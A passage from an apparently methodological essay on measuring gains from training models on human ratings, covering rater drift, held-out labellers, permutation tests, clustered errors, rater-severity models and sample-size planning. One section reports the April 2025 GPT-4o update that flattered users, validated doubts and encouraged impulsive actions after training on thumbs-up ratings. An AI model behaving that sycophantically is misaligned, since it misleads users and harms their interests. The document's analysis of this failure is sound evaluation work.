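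These physical measurements can't reflect a wish to please the researchers in the way a stated preference might. But the baseline was walking without assistance, so they show that the exoskeleton helped but not that personalisation did. One standard setting for everyone might have saved just as much energy. Showing a benefit from personalisation would require taking the same measurements with the person's learned setting and with a generic one.

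### Held-out labellers and repeated rounds

Developers of language models have used some of these tests since the early days of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons, so the model might have learned these people's tastes. To check, the researchers had a separate group, who supplied no training data, compare its answers with those of GPT-3. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who supplied the training data did.

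They also divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. They therefore kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing (50%) when the raters changed. But the held-out labellers came from the same contracting companies as the others, so the result may not extend to users in general.

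In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe a slower form of live rating. Crowdworkers talked to the company's best current models and chose between pairs of answers. Roughly every week, the researchers trained new models with these choices added to the data and gave them to the crowdworkers for the next round. To check that later rounds provided better data and not just more of it, they also compared models trained on equal amounts of data. Crowdworkers preferred the model whose data came partly from the later rounds.

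When training runs for several rounds, keeping the original model available lets the developer check the total gain directly. Adding up each version's small gain over its predecessor can give a misleading total. If each of ten new versions beats the one before in 55% of comparisons, adding the log-odds predicts that the last version will beat the original in 88%. But some of those wins might come from raters getting tired of the previous version's style, which would not make the last version any better than the original.

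Developers still commonly collect preference data in repeated batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with a new batch each week. The early batches help refine the task, and developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a developer held out any raters or tested its model on different days.

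Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users. Lambert notes that some applications use these preferences to train future models, while others use them only to compare models. If a company does both, its evaluation may reward the same mistakes as its training.

### User approval in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

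The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and introduced newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model, largely because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

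OpenAI's A/B tests used new conversations and probably many new users, but they still relied on user approval, the same kind of signal used in training. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will encourage a model to flatter, and their approval will then make the flattering model look better in the test. Adding more users would have made the company more confident in the result without removing any such bias.

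Users' approval is arguably part of what a developer wants. People use a chatbot for their own purposes, and they often know better than an expert tester whether an answer helped. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An evaluator who ignores approval may just replace the users' preferences with their own. For a drum program meant to make music that someone enjoys, approval is nearly the whole aim.

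This is a good argument for including approval in the evaluation, but not for relying on it alone. A person asking for medical advice wants a correct answer as well as a pleasant one, and may be unable to judge whether it is correct. The developer can keep the thumbs-up ratings, add separate tests of accuracy and sycophancy, and withhold a model that does well on approval but badly on those tests. It could also ask users some days later whether the advice was useful. OpenAI said after the incident that it would test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to testers' concerns.

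Another option is to have someone else do the rating. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the answers. An outsider has less reason to favour an answer that flatters the prompt's author. But outsiders may not know what the author needed, and a live conversation becomes impractical if it must wait for someone else to judge each reply. If the system is learning one person's taste, an outsider's ratings would reflect the wrong person's taste, so retesting the same person on another day is usually the better check.

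## How is drift measured and allowed for in the analysis?

If each rater judged items from both models in a shuffled or balanced order, the analysis can be simple. For each rater, the researcher subtracts the like rate for the untrained model from the like rate for the trained one, then averages these differences over the raters. The subtraction removes drift that affects both models equally.

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of raters. It reflects both noise in each person's ratings and real differences in how much people gained. Noise alone gives one drum-loop listener's difference a standard deviation of about 13 points. If true gains also varied between listeners with a standard deviation of 15 points, the observed differences would have a standard deviation of about 20 (√(13² + 15²)). The standard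 error of the average over 25 listeners would then be 4 points, compared with 2.5 from noise alone.

### Reshuffling the labels

A reshuffling test gives a p-value without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. For the drum-loop test it would work like this:

1. Leave every rating in its place in the session, but shuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained" among each listener's 60 ratings.
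2. Calculate the average difference again with the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

The test shuffles the labels that record which critic each loop came from. If the two critics' loops were equally likeable, the real labels would be like any other shuffle. The ratings stay in their original order, so the test automatically allows for any drift in them.

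The test has to shuffle the model labels by the same rule the experiment used to assign them. If the program shuffled items within groups of four, the test should too. If the program repeated the order ABBA and randomly chose which model was A for each rater, only two orders were possible per rater, so the test must swap all of a rater's labels or none. Swapping them all reverses the sign of that rater's difference between the models. With five raters there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and the study could not reach the usual 5% level however large the gain.

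The choice of test also depends on the claim. Shuffling within each listener tests whether training made a difference to anyone. Suppose the average gain is zero but individual gains vary by 15 points. With 25 listeners, this test would report a significant result about 20% of the time, correctly showing that training changed something but not that people benefit on average. Reversing the sign of each listener's whole difference is a safer way to test for an average benefit, provided that gains and losses of the same size would be equally common if there were none. The Wilcoxon test in the drum-loop study works this way, using the ranks of the differences.

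### Why 1,500 ratings count for fewer

The 25 drum-loop listeners gave 1,500 ratings in the evaluation phase, 750 for each critic. Comparing the critics as if every rating came from a different person gives a standard error of 2.5 points, however much the listeners differ in their gains. If their true gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 95% interval based on that standard error would contain the true average gain only about 79% of the time.

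Longer sessions make this mistake worse, because the extra ratings add information about these 25 people but not about anyone else. With 120 ratings per critic from each listener, the interval would be half as wide and would contain the true average only about 55% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard remedy, clustered standard errors. The paper applies them to test questions that come in related groups, but they work equally well for ratings grouped by rater. A group of perfectly correlated ratings counts as one observation, while uncorrelated ratings give the ordinary standard error.

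*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the formula for a simple case. If n ratings come from one group and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (variance of one rating / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 60 of them give as much information about a model's average rating as about nine independent ratings, and even an unlimited number would give only as much as ten. These figures understate the information about the difference between two models that the same person rates, because the person's general leniency raises both averages.

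The same paper checked votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt hardly changed the standard errors. But the check grouped votes by prompt, and few votes shared one, so the groups were tiny. It also did not group votes by voter, so it does not show whether votes by the same person are independent.

The effect is larger when several judgments share a source. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five judges who all compared the same pair of answers to each prompt. Intervals calculated to allow for the shared prompts contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 83–84% for intervals calculated as if every judgment were independent.

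Tracking each rater's behaviour across items can also change how many raters a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that do this with one that does not. Tracking raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

### A logistic model with drift in it

The average difference does not show how large the drift was or whether it affected the models differently. A logistic model can estimate both. Let M be 1 for a loop from the trained critic and 0 for one from the untrained critic, and let T run from 0 at the first item of the evaluation phase to 1 at the last. For listener i,

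log-odds of a like = a_i + (b + b_i) × M + (c + c_i) × T + e × M × T

- The rater term a_i is high for a lenient listener and low for a strict one. It is the log-odds that this person likes an untrained-critic loop at the start of the phase.
- The model term b is the average gap between the critics at the start, and b_i is how far this listener's gap lies above or below that average.
- The position term c is the average drift in ratings of the untrained critic's loops from the first item to the last, and c_i lets each listener drift differently.
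- The product term e is the change in the gap between the critics during the phase. If it is positive, the trained critic's lead grows.

In an earlier example, two models started with a like rate of 40%, and one ended at 55% and the other at 45%. In log-odds, this gives b = 0, c = 0.20 and e = 0.40. A researcher who reported only b would conclude the models were equally good, although one finished ten points ahead. If e is not zero, it is better to report the gap at the beginning, middle and end of the session.

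The product is also hard to estimate. With 25 listeners and 60 ratings each, its standard error is about 0.36, nearly as large as the effect in this example. Detecting an e of 0.40 with 80% probability would take about 160 listeners, even if the gap changed by the same amount for all of them. A nonsignificant product is therefore weak evidence that the gap stayed the same.

The answer can also depend on whether the gap is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose two models have like rates of 37% and 54%, and leniency then adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a like for every loop. The rates become 72% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 12 even though e is zero. A researcher should look at the percentages before concluding that listeners' relative liking for the models changed.

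A straight line also fits some kinds of drift badly. If ratings are odd only for the first five items, a separate term for those items is better than a slope over all 60. In the learning phase, this model cannot separate the effect of training from drift, because training and trial position increase together.

### Repeating items without telling the rater

A hidden repeat is an item that the rater judges twice without being told it will return. If a listener hears the same loop at trial 5 and trial 75, its quality q is the same both times, so the change in log-odds is d(75) − d(5). Repeats can therefore measure drift during the learning phase, which ordinary ratings cannot.

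Suppose the program replays 20 early loops near the end and a listener's like rate for them rises from 20% to 35%. The standard error of this difference is about 14 points for one person, so the rise could easily be chance, but it is below 3 points for 25 people. The program should pick the loops at random from the early trials, because if it replayed only loops that the listener had liked, the like rate could only stay the same or fall. The program should also leave the second ratings out of training.

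Familiarity with a loop or memory of the first answer can affect the second rating. Memory mattered little for beauty ratings, but Pombo and colleagues also cite a survey in which an estimated 17% of people could reproduce an earlier answer from memory. An alternative to repeating loops is to mix new loops from the untrained critic into the learning phase. That critic never changes, so a rise in the like rate for its loops reflects a change in the listener.

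Repeated ratings can also reveal order effects. A researcher can have people rate one set of items twice in the same order and another set twice in different orders. If neighbouring items influence the ratings, an item's two ratings should differ more when the order changes. Pombo and colleagues found no such increase for beauty ratings of varied photographs. This is reassuring for varied drum loops, but less so for loops that all share one style.

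### What 80 hidden repeats showed

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of academic writing, combined hidden repeats with random order. Two of its authors read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" and marked whether each use annoyed them. They did this in two batches on different days, with a separate random order for each person. In each batch, 40 early sentences appeared again later under new identifiers, giving 80 repeats per person.

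| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Share "annoying" in each fifth of the order | 6, 11, 10, 12, 8% | 5, 6, 8, 6, 9% |
| Odds of "annoying" at the end relative to the start | 0.9 (p = 0.88) | 2.5 (p = 0.07) |

The last row comes from a logistic regression on position, whose coefficient is much like the term c above. An odds ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a drift of about 0.92 in log-odds, which is larger than the hypothetical drift that took drum-loop listeners from 20% to 35%.

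The second annotator's rate was flat within each batch but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026. The repeats could not detect this jump because both showings of a sentence fell within the same batch. Detecting it would have required showing some of the first day's sentences again on the second day. The two batches also contained different sentences, so part of the jump could be chance.

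Even within a batch, the repeats were a weak test. The annotators found only 7 to 9% of uses annoying, so a random set of 80 would contain about five to seven annoying ones. Most of the unchanged labels were for sentences unlikely to annoy anyone. Repeating borderline items would reveal a shift in standards sooner, but the researcher would need to choose them using other people's ratings to avoid selecting on the rater's own first answer.

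Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that, because the order was random, drift raised or lowered the rates for all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves. This is reasonable for a criterion shift, but the first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to certain uses, which could affect some groups more than others. The researchers therefore also recalculated each result from the first batch alone, and found that the large difference between papers from 2019 and 2026 was already present in that batch. A drum-loop researcher could likewise recalculate each result from the first half of the evaluation phase.

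When items have correct answers, researchers can measure changes in reliability without repeating items. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracks individual workers as each sorts 200 small photographs into categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy fell sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered, while still passing eight of ten attention checks. These two workers were selected as examples of drift, so they do not show how common it is. Ratings of drum loops have no correct answers, but a session could include simple checks, such as asking whether the last loop contained a cowbell, to detect people who have stopped listening.

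### Rater models from educational testing

Examination boards have long had to compare essays marked by different people. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of the work from the severity of the marker. For ratings on a scale,

log(chance of rating k / chance of rating k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

The threshold is how hard it is to move this rater from a rating of k − 1 to k. For a single like button, the formula reduces to quality minus severity. This is the same as q + d, where d is severity with its sign reversed. A loop with a 50% chance of a like from an average rater has a 38% chance from a rater whose severity is 0.5.

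*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. T5, a conventionally trained model, had the highest average rating, but two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of it after the adjustment. The paper attributes such changes to some sources having harsher raters.

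The new ranking needs more support. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately to each source because they could not estimate a combined version. They call the results a proof of concept.

The correction for severity works only if raters rate some of the same loops. If Ann rates one set and Ben rates another, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether Ann is harsher or her loops are worse. In a personalised session, each listener hears different loops, so the researcher would have to add a common set that everybody rates. The model also assumes that an item has the same quality for everyone. If Ann likes sparse rhythms and Ben does not, the model treats part of that difference as error, although a personal critic should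 learn it. Rater models are therefore better suited to systems that serve many people than to systems that learn one person's taste.

### When severity changes over time

The standard rater model gives each person one severity for the whole period. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how useful this can be and where it can fail. They studied an AI system that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until late May, when a second joined and began scoring about half of each batch.

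The second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Having the second reviewer score half the work would therefore lower a batch's average by about 0.40 standard deviations, even if the system had not changed. The raw scores levelled off after the second reviewer joined, but the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

This adjustment works only if the first reviewer kept the same standard for five months. If that reviewer had slowly become more lenient, the adjusted scores would have risen without any improvement in the system. The overlap could reveal a change in one reviewer relative to the other, but not a change that both shared. Zhang and Esposito also looked at support tickets, which do not depend on the reviewers. Complaints related to interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones. This is some evidence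 that the system improved, though users may also have become less inclined to complain.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that constant severity is often unrealistic when people mark for several hours or days. Some models instead estimate a separate severity for each hour or session. These estimates are noisy, since each uses only a fraction of the person's ratings. Uto's model assumes that severity usually changes gradually:

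severity in this period = severity in the last period + a random change

The model estimates the typical size of the random changes in each rater's severity, which is larger for raters who drift than for steady ones. Ratings from neighbouring periods then help to estimate a rater's severity in each period. Uto reports that this made the estimates more accurate.

A statistical model that lets rater severity change over time must still separate severity from output quality. This is easier in essay marking, where each essay's quality stays fixed and several markers can read the same one. The output of a model being trained live changes over time, so the analysis needs repeated items, a common set or a frozen model as an anchor.

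### What a balanced order leaves behind

If each model's item appears first in the pair equally often, a rater's preference for the first position doesn't favour either model. That preference can still make the difference between the models look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues derive this effect in the OSCAR paper for language models that judge other models' answers, and the same mathematics applies to human choices.

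Let x be the log-odds that the rater would choose A over B without any preference for a position. If appearing first adds β to an item's log-odds, the average chance of choosing A over the two orders is

½ × [σ(x + β) + σ(x − β)]

where σ converts log-odds to a probability. When A and B are equally good, x is 0 and this average is exactly 50%, so neither model gains an advantage. But the curve is flatter than it should be near that point. Measured in log-odds, its slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − D², where D = tanh(β/2) is how much more often the rater chooses the first of two equal items than the second.

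If β is 1, the rater chooses the first of two equal items 73% of the time and the second 27%. D is then 0.46, D² is 0.21, and the curve is about 21% flatter near equality. The drum critic's gain of 0.69 in log-odds corresponds to winning 67% of pairs if position has no effect. With β = 1, the listener chooses the better item 84% of the time when it comes first and 42% when it comes second. The average is 63%, which corresponds to an apparent gain of only 0.55.

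This happens because position decides many of the choices, so quality has less influence on them. Researchers can correct for it by recording which item came first and including a position term in the logistic model. A researcher who saves only the winner's name can't add this term later.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 language-model judges, and the measured flattening closely matched its predictions. For one judge, averaging over both orders gave a sensitivity to quality that was only 54% of the estimate that included position. Human raters may have much weaker preferences for a position. A person who chooses the first of two equal items 60% of the time has a D of 0.2, which flattens the curve by only 4%.

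Averaging over drift has the same effect on single ratings, though usually a tiny one. If a listener's like rate rises steadily from 40% to 55%, pooling the ratings shrinks the gap by less than 1%. Differences between listeners matter more. If their leniency varies with a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit, pooling everyone's ratings shrinks the gap by about 17% near a like rate of 50%. The a_i term in the logistic model prevents this.

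### More raters or longer sessions

Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. True gains vary between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each rater judges m items from each model. The number of raters needed is about

7.85 × (2 × 0.45 × 0.55/m + 0.15²) / 0.10²

The first term in the brackets is the noise in one person's difference, which falls as m rises. The second is the real variation between people, which more ratings per person cannot reduce. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The last column adds 80 learning-phase ratings per person, as in the drum-loop study.

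| Ratings per model | Raters needed | Evaluation ratings in total | Total with the learning phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 1,140 | 5,700 |
| 30 | 31 | 1,860 | 4,340 |
| 60 | 25 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 120 | 21 | 5,040 | 6,720 |
| Unlimited | 18 | – | – |

Going from 30 to 60 ratings per model reduces the number of raters needed by only six, but each rater has to judge twice as many loops in the evaluation phase. Doubling the ratings per model from 30 reduces the standard error by 11%, compared with 29% for doubling the number of raters. Longer sessions may help even less, since tired raters give noisier answers. The formula slightly underestimates the number of raters needed when samples are small, so it is sensible to recruit two or three more than it gives.

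With 80 learning ratings per person, the total number of ratings needed is lowest when each model is evaluated with about 30 ratings, the number that the drum-loop study used. Shorter evaluations require more raters, and each new rater must first train a model.

The standard deviation of 15 points in true gains is an assumption, and the number of raters needed depends heavily on it. If it were 25 points, the experimenter would need about 62 raters giving 30 ratings per model, or 56 giving 60, so longer sessions would hardly help. If it were only 5 points, the experimenter would need about 15 raters giving 30 ratings per model, or 9 giving 60, and longer sessions could be worthwhile when raters are hard to find.

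A pilot study can give a better estimate of how much true gains vary between raters. The experimenter subtracts the variance that noise would produce from the variance of the observed differences between raters. With 30 ratings per model, for instance, noise has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so an observed standard deviation of 20 implies a true one of about 15 (√(20² − 13²)). A pilot with only five or ten people gives a very rough estimate, so the experimenter should also check how many raters a larger value would require. Unless people gain very similar amounts, the money is usually better spent on more raters than on longer sessions.
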